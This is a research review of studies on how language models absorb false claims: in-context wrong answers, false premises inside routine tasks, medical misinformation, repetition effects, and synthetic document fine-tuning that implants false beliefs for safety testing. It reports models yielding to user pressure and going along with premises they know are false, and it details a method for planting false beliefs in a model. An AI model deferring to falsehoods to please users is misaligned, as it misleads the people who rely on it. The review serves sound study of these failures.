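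Other results are hard to reconcile with this account. The misleading prefix had a similar effect with correct answers, which should have pointed to a reliable author. With the two-character prompt, if the model took the instruction to choose a character at face value, it should have given many wrong answers before seeing any examples, but its rate of wrong answers started near zero. And in the formula, a long enough run of false answers overcomes any starting expectation. After 1,024 false sums, GPT-4 should have been almost certain, yet it still completed most sums correctly. The account can be correct only if GPT-4 treated the sums as somebody else's text and its own reply as a fresh start, which is possible but not tested by the experiment.

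*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found a similar ceiling with flipped labels. Models predicted the flipped labels much better than chance, but their accuracy leveled off below what they achieved with normal labels, and they stayed less certain of their answers. More examples of the flipped rule should have kept closing that gap. Models seem to update on the apparent author or rule in roughly the Bayesian direction, but what they learned in training seems to limit how far they go.

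The best recent support for this account comes from a task that doesn't involve false facts. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) had models estimate numbers from a written description and a set of examples. With reasoning on, four of six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6, made nearly the same predictions as a reference predictor. When the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong and specified what would be true in that case, models with reasoning relied on the description less if the examples contradicted it. So current models can weigh conflicting evidence well when the prompt states the odds, which a list of wrong answers does not do.

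### Flipped labels in later models

Most of the models described so far date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. Work on flipped labels, in which every example in the prompt has the opposite of its true label, comes closest to a continuous series of tests. Most of these papers treat following the flipped labels as a skill, since it shows that a model can learn a new rule from its prompt, but the same behavior is a failure if the concern is that models will repeat false examples.

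*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models with examples whose labels were flipped. A model that scores 80% after normal examples should score 20% after flipped ones if it has fully adopted the new rule. On a two-way task, a score near 50% means it has adopted neither rule. Small models mostly stayed at or above chance even when every label was flipped, while large ones fell below it. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found larger models easier to sway in tests with 16 examples, both with and without chat training. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning weakened the ability to follow flipped labels, and further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols for labels restored it.

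Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight more recent open models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on eight classification tasks. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% after correct labels and 52.8% after flipped ones. That gap of 26.5 points is close to GPT-J's 28, with a fifth as many examples, although the datasets and scoring differ. On one set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, and by the 80-to-20 standard that is right, since 47.4% is about chance. But eight flipped examples were still enough to remove nearly all of the model's accuracy above chance on this task.

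More examples can have a larger effect on a model of the same size. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave open models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 40 worked examples, each with sound reasoning followed by a false final answer. Four or five examples hardly changed accuracy. With 40, the models systematically reversed their answers to a yes-or-no question about coin flips. On date questions and school mathematics, where the false answers were random and so gave the models no rule to copy, accuracy fell by nearly half.

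The date and mathematics results are probably the best evidence in the later literature for the original prediction, because a model can't get those questions wrong by learning a new meaning for "yes". But confusion would also lower accuracy, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure which wrong answers the models gave. They found that the probabilities the models assigned to their own words fluctuated more after false examples, which could equally reflect confusion or imitation. Writing out the reasoning first gave the models no lasting protection against the false examples.

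Prompting looks like a weaker way than training to impose a reversed rule. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to answer "no" when the right answer was "yes", and "yes" when it was "no". The model did very badly with only examples in the prompt, and much better with fine-tuning.

### Models that reason before answering

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, which none of the models in the early experiments did. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran the closest modern equivalent of the wrong-answer test. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong.

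Each turn was scored on whether the model added the right amount to the previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Because accuracy also drops as a conversation gets longer, histories with and without errors were compared at the same length. Without reasoning, models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Past mistakes had no effect on recent models that used reasoning.

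This encouraging result comes from a task that suits reasoning unusually well, because the prompt contains everything the model needs to redo the sum from scratch. Reasoning models do worse when the prompt contains a failed attempt at the problem they have to solve. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), a failed attempt biased new solutions toward similar errors, though less in frontier models than in small open ones. On a puzzle that involves making 24 from given numbers, the new solutions were measurably closer in structure to the failed one. Correct examples can also mislead. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copied steps, and even the final answer, from a worked example that only shared some wording with the question.

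In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that a mistaken answer in the conversation lowered the performance of commercial models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Across their experiments, repeating a mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. The tests were small (43 problems about shapes, 50 in coding), and here too the mistake was an answer to the same question. A model that repeats it may be deferring to the user or reusing a draft, without inferring anything about how reliable the answers in the conversation are, so the result doesn't bear directly on the prediction of Burns and colleagues.

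Nobody seems to have rerun the test with wrong factual answers on the frontier models of 2026 and published the results. The 70% for GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to current systems, and it's unclear whether the figure would now be higher or lower. Larger models pick up patterns in a prompt more readily, which should make them more likely to copy wrong answers, while instruction tuning and reasoning appear to make this less likely. A proper test would place forty or more wrong factual answers in the assistant's own turns and compare the results with those from an equally long run of correct answers, with reasoning on and off. It would also record which wrong answers the model gives and whether any errors stay within the subject of the examples. For now, the firmest evidence on recent models concerns false statements about the same thing the user is asking about.

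## False information supplied in the prompt

When a prompt contains a false statement about what the user is asking, the prompt favors a different answer than the model's parametric knowledge does. The user may assert the statement directly or paste a document that contains it. The statement can also be a premise hidden in a task, as when someone asks for the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008 (the car came out in 2012). Chatbots that search the web can retrieve pages that create the same conflict.

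Users usually want a model to follow the prompt over its training. Someone who pastes in a contract wants to know what that contract provides, however unusual its terms. A model also needs text in the prompt to answer questions about events after its training data ends. Developers add retrieved documents to prompts partly for this reason and partly to reduce fabrication. But a document that corrects an outdated fact and one that asserts a falsehood both contradict what the model learned in training, so the model can't distinguish them by the contradiction alone. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, accept that models should generally follow the context, but suggest that they should also question improbable evidence, as a doctor would. They leave open where the boundary should lie. A high susceptibility rate is therefore partly a side effect of the useful tendency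 to follow the context, and it also depends on the prompt's instructions.

### The user's turn and the assistant's turn

Han and colleagues tested whether it matters who appears to have supplied the falsehood. Their questions came from Farm, a dataset that Xu, Lin and colleagues built for an earlier study of persuasion, *The Earth is Flat because...*. Each multiple-choice question they used comes with three paragraphs of argument for a particular wrong option. For example, one argument is that Virginia must have been the first US state because English colonists founded Jamestown in 1607. The correct answer is Delaware. Han and colleagues used 1,464 of the 1,952 questions. They left out a group in which the text only denied the right answer, because they wanted to see whether models would pick a specific wrong one.

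They placed the first paragraph in the conversation in three ways. In the single-turn version, the user sends the question, the options and the paragraph in one message. In the second version, the user sends the paragraph as a separate message. In the third, the paragraph appears as a message from the assistant, as if the model had written it. All three end with the user asking for the correct answer. The table gives susceptibility rates in percent, averaged over the three groups of questions.

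| Model | Single turn | User's document | Assistant's document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 61.8 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.9 | 76.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 62.4 | 70.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 46.5 | 54.1 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 74.9 | 80.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 43.2 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 65.1 | 70.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 58.5 | 54.5 | 65.7 |
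| Mistral 7B, chat | 55.1 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 44.1 | 55.9 | 61.8 |

The base versions of all four models, which have had no instruction tuning, were most susceptible to the assistant's document. After tuning, all but Qwen2.5 were most susceptible to the user's document. Han and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning shifts a model's reliance from the assistant to the user.

In absolute terms, the assistant's document lost influence only in Llama 3. Tuning made the other three models follow the false paragraph more often in every arrangement, by between 7 and 32 points. Part of this rise may be because tuned models are better at following instructions, and the system prompt told the models to answer "based on the document". The base models also have no chat format of their own, so Han and colleagues had to make up labels for the two speakers, and "the assistant's turn"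 means less for these models.

Putting the falsehood in its own message raised the rate in every chat model on every group of questions, typically by 5 to 8 points, and by an average of 22 in Mistral. Three of the four base models showed the same pattern, so it probably doesn't come from instruction tuning. Adding the second and third paragraphs did not consistently make models more susceptible. It narrowed the gap between the user's document and the assistant's in most chat models, but not in GPT-4o or Mistral.

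Han and colleagues also tested a warning that told the models to rely on their own knowledge if the document appeared to be incorrect. On one group of questions, this cut GPT-4o's rate by about 69% of its original value and GPT-4o mini's by about 20%, while the open models hardly changed. The large drop for GPT-4o suggests that it could often detect that the document was wrong but had followed it because it was instructed to.

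The style of argument mattered less than one might expect. Farm contains versions of each falsehood that appeal to logic, to credible sources or to emotion. Han and colleagues used the logical version because earlier work had found it the most persuasive, but in their results for the user's document, the appeal to credible sources did slightly better on average in five of the six chat models.

### Persuasion over several turns

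A user can also keep arguing after the model has answered correctly, and Xu, Lin and colleagues had built Farm to test this. Han and colleagues, summarizing the findings of that period, report that models that at first reject a false claim may still give in if the user repeats it or keeps challenging them.

Newer models can still give in to false claims. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resisted the claim that the Earth is flat while the dispute was about facts, but accepted it once the user made the dispute about trust between them. The paper defines a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, as navigation and time zones depend on the shape of the Earth. Someone who really gave up such a belief would have to revise many others. A model that declares the Earth flat at the end of an emotional exchange may only be playing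 along.

Such changes of answer usually do not outlast the conversation. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) collected 115 cases in which a model had adopted a false claim. When the experimenters sent the original request again, 108 of the answers were correct. This makes it hard to interpret the common check of repeating the original question after persuasion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes persuading GPT-4o-mini of falsehoods and then confirming each change this way, "without persuasion context". If that means a fresh conversation, the model should usually return to its first answer.

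Recovery within the conversation is much harder. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, only 24 of 115 responses were strictly correct when the prompt combined a further false claim with verified evidence against it.

### Medical falsehoods

False medical claims can do direct harm, and they often appear in authoritative forms. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) put fabricated medical claims into hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* describes one false note that recommended cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus. The study tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, according to a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The models also had to identify fallacies in arguments for the false claims, and some did better than others.

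Overall, the models accepted the false material about 32% of the time, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Errors in discharge notes misled them more often than errors in social media posts. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said in a statement quoted by Reuters that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. Larger models tended to do better, though *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes exceptions that suggest safety training matters as well as size.

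The notes and posts probably contained different false claims, so the gap between them may not be due to the clinical style. A cleaner comparison keeps the claim the same and changes only the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) did this using invented facts about fictional people, places and products. It gave 13 open models two conflicting tables, each attributed to a different kind of source. Eleven of the models favored both government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. An official-looking source can therefore increase acceptance by itself, at least when the model has no prior knowledge of the facts.

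Mo and colleagues tested how absurd a medical claim has to be before models object. They started from 203 questions on which experts had drawn conclusions from clinical trials, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure more than a placebo. In both the question and the trial reports, they replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They changed nothing else, so the reports now described trials of bowling balls or mustard gas. They gave the resulting 809 test items to nine models, which could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

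Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often, so they could partly recognize that the treatments were nonsensical. With the reports in the prompt, they answered much as they had for the real drugs. A prompt that encouraged skepticism helped only a little. Even with that prompt, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Larger models, reasoning models and a model trained on medical text did no better. In one open model, adding the reports concentrated nearly all the probability on a single answer before the model generated any text.

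The models' written reasoning was no more critical. When the prompt included the reports, up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances showed no awareness of a problem. In one response, a model worked out how to compare the "ladder" group of patients with the control group. In another, a model decided that "SIM card" might mean a flat material that the body could perhaps absorb. In a few responses the models objected, including one where a model questioned a study because cocaine would never be part of HIV treatment.

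These results are less serious than they seem, because the questions asked what the outcome was "given these studies". The answer "higher" is correct about what the altered studies found, even when the treatment named is a toaster. Such an answer repeats the false claim without clearly endorsing it, and the prompt can reasonably be read as an exercise with swapped words. The main failure is that the models rarely mentioned the problem with the treatment. A patient asking about a toxic treatment would need that warning far more than an accurate summary of the trials.

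Mo and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5-7B represented the word "toaster" as it processed the reports. They trained a probe to distinguish ordinary objects from real treatments and applied it at each mention. After about six mentions, the model consistently represented the toaster as a treatment. This did not happen when they inserted the word into random sentences from medical trials, so the false evidence caused the shift. The finding comes from one word in one small model, but it fits the rest of their results.

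### Premises that pass during a routine task

In the experiments so far, the question was about the false statement itself. In everyday use, the false statement is often incidental, as when a user asks for a summary or a paragraph for a paper and the request assumes something false. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models would write medical misinformation on request even when they had the knowledge to recognize that the request made no sense. The paper used drugs with one brand name and one generic name, so a request that treats the two names as different medicines has a false premise.

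Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, measured how much the surrounding task affects whether models correct false premises. They had a model write 300 requests with false premises, such as a request to summarize Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity (the prize was for the photoelectric effect), and checked each by hand. They first gave the models each request on its own. Then they added details of an ordinary task, drawn from lists: who the user is, the output format, and an instruction to stick to the task, such as "no disclaimers needed". They used up to ten such framings for each premise. Another model judged whether each response corrected the premise or went along with it, and it agreed with human annotators on 93.5% of a sample.

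The main measure is the suppression rate. It takes the premises that a model corrects when they are presented alone and gives the share that the model goes along with in at least one of ten task framings. The rate ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1. Counting a premise as suppressed when only one framing succeeds inflates these figures. If each framing independently got the model to go along with a premise 15% of the time, at least one of ten would succeed about 80% of the time ($1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$). Chen and colleagues also report how often models fully accepted the premise in a single prompt that combined all the components, which is closer to what a user would experience. The table shows both measures for five models, in percent.

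| Model | Corrects the premise alone | Accepts it in at least one of up to ten framings | Fully accepts it in a single framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 89.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 82.9 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 81.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 31.0 | 4.0 |

GPT-5.1 ranks worst of the five models on the first measure of acceptance but better than three of the others on the second. The effect is still large on the stricter measure. Without the task details, the models fully accepted at most 5% of the premises.

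When Chen and colleagues added one component at a time, the user's background had almost no effect (0.4 points on average), while a length limit added 8.9 points and a mild instruction to stick to the task added 10.1. Gemini accepted 15% of the premises with no length limit, 29% with a limit of 50 words, and 40% with a limit of 3,000, so the limit didn't work by leaving too little room for a correction. It seems more likely that any detailed specification makes the model treat the request as a job to complete.

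More explicit wording had a stronger effect. When a research-paper request included the phrase "no need to verify the basics", Gemini accepted 84% of the premises and GPT-5.1 accepted 61%. Telling the models to state the claim as fact without caveats raised these figures to 97% and 90%. But when the prompt also told them to ignore safety guidelines, acceptance fell to 75% and 38%. Chen and colleagues suggest that such wording triggers the refusals that models learn in safety training.

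Some of the permissive behavior is defensible. A user who asks for no disclaimers is asking the model not to interrupt. With Qwen3.5-9B, the premises that most often went unchallenged were about nonexistent product versions, and a model can't rule out a version newer than its training data. False attributions, such as the one about Einstein, went unchallenged least often.

Chen and colleagues argue that Qwen3.5-9B registers the error but fails to act on it. Their evidence comes from 134 false premises that the model corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a task. The model's internal representation of the false words was nearly identical in both cases, and it assigned those words about the same probability. In the early layers, its attention to the false claim was only about 60% as strong within a task as when the claim appeared alone. In the late layers,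 it was more than twice as strong, but by then the model's internal state had already diverged from the one that led to a correction.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Surprise measures how predictable the words are, and an unusual true statement can be as surprising as a false one. A longer prompt also spreads attention over more words, which could explain the drop in the early layers. An intervention provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal states in the two conditions and added it back at a middle layer while the model worked on a task. The model then corrected 58% of the premises, compared with 20.5% when they only instructed it to check facts. In a smaller test, it corrected 10% when they added a random vector instead. These results support their main claim that the task affects whether the model uses its knowledge,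 though the intervention also lowered its score on a general exam from 78% to 61%.

### Repeating the claim within one prompt

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) first tested for it in a language model, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, using statements that were neither obviously true nor obviously false. The model gave higher truth ratings to statements it had already seen, but its ratings of their interest, importance and sentiment did not change significantly.

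Later models differ widely in how much repetition raises their truth ratings. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models act as social media users and read five news feeds in a row, with one statement appearing in every feed. The models then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. Truth ratings were higher for the repeated statement than for the new ones by 1.01 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.98 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5-nano showed no significant difference. Repetition raised Qwen's importance ratings even more than its truth ratings, which suggests a general preference for familiar text. Only Gemma clearly showed the human pattern, in which truth ratings rise most.

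In Gemma, the effect was largest for statements to which the model initially gave low truth ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues' regression predicts that a statement rated 2 when new would be rated about 3.6 after appearing five times in the prompt, while one rated 6 would stay near 6.1. But the comparison is between five appearances and none, so it can't show whether appearances after the first had any further effect.

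Schuster and colleagues compared showing a claim once with showing it twice. The claim came from a social media user and conflicted with one from a government agency, which most models preferred when each claim appeared once. When the researchers repeated the table containing the user's claim, all 13 models preferred that claim, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Attributing the second copy to a different user had about the same effect (34 points). When a single table named both users, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government agency's claim. The models were therefore responding much more to the repeated text than to the number of sources. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preference.

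More copies don't keep adding to the effect indefinitely. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, prove that under idealized conditions, including an unlimited context window, the model's answer probabilities converge as the number of copies grows. The basic reason is that an attention head computes a weighted average. As a simplification, suppose that the rest of the prompt has total weight $w$ and each copy of the claim adds weight $c$. Then $N$ copies receive the share

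$$\frac{Nc}{w + Nc}$$

If $c = w$, one copy receives 50% of the attention, four receive 80% and ten receive 91%, so each additional copy has less effect. The theorem shows that the probabilities settle, but not necessarily on the repeated claim. Hu and colleagues describe some answers that flip at once, some that flip only after many copies, and some that never flip. Identical copies therefore differ from the independent wrong answers in the Bayesian account of in-context examples, where each new answer multiplies the odds.

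Repetition can clearly make small open models more likely to accept a claim, but the best-controlled tests used claims the models knew little or nothing about. When the models did know the facts, repeated false information quickly lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o resisted it, according to an experiment by Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) cited by Bouleimen and colleagues. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's leading models respond to repeated claims that contradict their knowledge.

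Acceptance can also rise when the prompt doesn't contain the claim. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested five models on false claims about wind energy after they read passages on other subjects, which contained neither the claims nor evidence about them. Acceptance rose in all five, by about 4 to 27 percentage points depending on the claim. It rose 14 points more for false claims than for matching true ones, but the models already accepted about 89% of the true ones, leaving less room for an increase. Bouleimen and colleagues partly controlled for such effects, because their models rated the repeated and new statements in the same conversation. Han and colleagues compared a false document only with no document, so some of the susceptibility they measured could come from the extra text alone. A control with an irrelevant document would show how much.

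## Fine-tuning on documents that assert a false claim

Models can also learn false claims through training, and researchers have developed ways to teach them such claims deliberately, mostly to test the safety of AI systems. For example, an evaluator might want a model to treat a test as real use. Because the researchers tuned their methods until models adopted the false claims, their results probably show a larger effect than accidental exposure to falsehoods would have.

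### From one sentence to 40,000 documents

SDF is the most successful of these methods, and Slocum and colleagues give the fullest account of how well it works. Their version starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios, the description includes an economist who discovered this in 2018, a brain-imaging study that explains it, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that profits from it, all invented. A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per claim.

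The training works like pretraining. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started every synthetic document with a short marker that the model read but did not have to predict. Without these two measures, models brought up the claim in answers to barely related questions. The marker seems to help because the model learns to raise the subject when it sees the marker, while still learning the content.

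Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing how many distinct prompts they used to write them. At the low end, every document was a paraphrase of the original description, which is a much simpler approach. Variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the results on questions that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A likely reason is that training rewards a model for using the claim only where it helps to predict the text. If the claim appears in recipes, safety manuals and equipment reviews, the model has to use it in all of them. Plain explanatory text also did worse than documents, even with the same number of tokens. Synthetic conversations did as well as documents, provided the model trained on the user's messages as well as the assistant's.

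### Twenty-four claims and three methods

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 claims in four classes, according to how strongly each one conflicts with what a model has already learned.

| Class | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
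| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a recent event in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Assad's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |

The last class of claims provides the weakest evidence because the unmodified model already favored many of them, and the published list includes at least one real event, the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers.

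They injected one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and they kept the best one for each claim. The second method was SDF. The third was AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly. It finds a layer involved in recalling the existing fact and treats a weight matrix $W$ there as a lookup table. The internal representation $k$ of a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, is the key, and the matrix returns a value that leads to "350 °F". AlphaEdit looks for a change $\Delta$ that makes the same key return the value for "450 °F" and leaves other lookups alone:

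$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v_{\text{new}}, \qquad \Delta K_0 \approx 0$$

The columns of $K_0$ are keys collected from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

Editing suits single associations, but the claims here were short narratives, so Slocum and colleagues had to split them into one-sentence edits. Edits with too little context did not connect into a story, while too much context made them imprecise because the key also represented the surrounding words. Editing performed poorly on nearly every test, and adding more rewordings of each sentence did not help. It may do better on the simple substitutions it was designed for.

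### Using the claim without being asked about it

The first group of tests measured generality, meaning whether a model applies the claim when it performs practical tasks, answers questions about the claim's consequences or makes rough numerical estimates. Prompted and SDF-trained models both applied the claims at high rates, although less often for egregious claims in the practical tasks, while edited models mostly did not apply them.

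In one test, the models had to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programs in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The model trained on the Fibonacci claim cited the invented brain-imaging study and hedge fund as reasons for demand, and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the Fibonacci effect but estimated $23 million, and the edited model gave about the same figure without mentioning the effect. These are single answers, so the amounts mean little, but they show that a trained claim can appear in answers about distant subjects. Training on the inverse cube law also changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

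The effect of the training also carried over to other languages. All the documents were in English, but the SDF models endorsed the claims just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. This suggests that the models learned more than how to recite English sentences.

### Holding to the claim when challenged

Prompted and trained models differed much more in robustness, which is whether a model keeps to the claim under pressure. In the Kansas example, 59% of voters had actually rejected the amendment. When both models were instructed to distrust what they had been taught and answer from first principles, the trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it.

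In another test, the models read a false account of the vote, were told that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and were asked what was wrong with it. The trained model objected to a minor detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the error and gave the correct result.

In the third test, Claude argued against the claim over four turns. The trained model answered each objection with details from its training documents, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually called its account "problematic", though it never gave the real result. Across the 24 claims, trained models mostly kept to the false version in all these tests, except for egregious claims, while prompted models often abandoned it.

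The egregious claims also produced inconsistent behavior. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it. When Slocum and colleagues showed models the full true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely, neither prompting nor SDF produced high belief rates for egregious claims. A single belief rate can't describe such a model well, which fits the suggestion in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* that models have a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs.

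Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the claims and tried four ways of making it think longer, including telling it to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day. None of the four consistently lowered the belief rate. The model switched between the true and false versions while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, and for the more plausible claims it usually switched from true to false. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself after that. Current models can reason usefully for much longer, so this result may not apply to them.

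### Whether the claim looks true from the inside

The third group of tests used truth probes. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements about which categories real companies, artists, plants and so on belong to, then applied it to the injected claims. A claim counted as successfully injected only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. By this measure, both prompting and SDF did well except on the most egregious claims.

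However, when the statements appeared in conversations instead of multiple-choice questions, this probe also classified many false versions as true in the unmodified model. It may work less well in conversations.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any single direction in the activations could separate injected falsehoods from truths. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on documents for 20 false and 20 true facts, and added 20 facts that the training had not covered to the comparison. They then trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The injected true facts are an important control because without them a probe could succeed just by detecting which subjects had appeared in synthetic documents.

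The probes detected most of the injected falsehoods, but missed every after-cutoff claim and three of the five before-cutoff ones. So this kind of probe couldn't distinguish the more plausible claims from real knowledge. It could distinguish the others, but this doesn't prove that the model represented them as false. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and one of the probes responded partly to whether something was normal or unusual. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a trained model often stated the injected claim, probably also because of this wording.

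### What makes a claim take hold

The plausibility of a claim is a good predictor of whether training will work. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability the original model assigned to the false option in a two-way question. On most tests, this explained about 60% of the variation in results between the 24 claims. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility on a scale of 1 to 10 were a much weaker predictor.

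The number of documents matters too, especially for implausible claims. In runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents, the false version typically began to dominate somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Repeated passes over a small set worked about as well as a single pass over a large one for the more plausible claims, but not for egregious ones. For example, one false claim was that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment, which reviewers then obey. Its belief rate was 80% after one pass over 40,000 documents, but 50% after many passes over 2,000. The synthetic documents made up a large part of the training text in all these runs, so the results don't show how small a share of a larger corpus would be enough.

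Slocum and colleagues took poor drafts of the documents, with inconsistencies and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the overall story, or having them state the claim more directly, raised the belief rate substantially, while making them look more authentic had much less effect.

The apparent credibility of the sources also made little difference. Belief rates were about the same whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered the rates on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. None of these versions attributed the claims to a disreputable source, such as a known hoaxer, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would lower belief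 rates.

Openly labeling the documents as false lowered the belief rate for egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. One version began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version specified which parts were untrue, and another described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". When Slocum and colleagues asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized that they weren't. The original Llama model also rated most of the unlabeled documents as clearly synthetic, but training on them still worked. A model's ability to judge a document when asked seems to have little effect on what it learns from training on that document.

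Slocum and colleagues prevented a model from adopting the false claims by training it on conversations in which a system prompt gave the false description, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model did not endorse even the plausible claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. The prompt may also have helped by making the false answers easy to predict, so that training changed the weights less. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents, where it blocked the egregious claims but only weakened the others.

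Larger models were no less likely to believe the false claims. In open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, belief rates stayed level or rose with size. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which Slocum and colleagues trained on conversations, the method worked best on the largest model. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a description of SDF did not make it more resistant.

### Learning which sources to trust

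Models can still learn from experience that one source is more reliable than another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this with two invented sources, each represented by a random string of letters. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names were replaced with random aliases. A "definition" consisted of a source's string, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

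In the first stage, the training text contained definitions of the aliases and questions and answers about them. The answers always fit the definitions from one source. For example, if that source defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The answers never fit the definitions from the other source. In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions from both sources, without any questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the newly defined people.

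The model answered better when the definition came from the source that had been reliable. The second stage of training did not reward this difference, because the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and it was larger when the model was asked directly for the person's name. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size.

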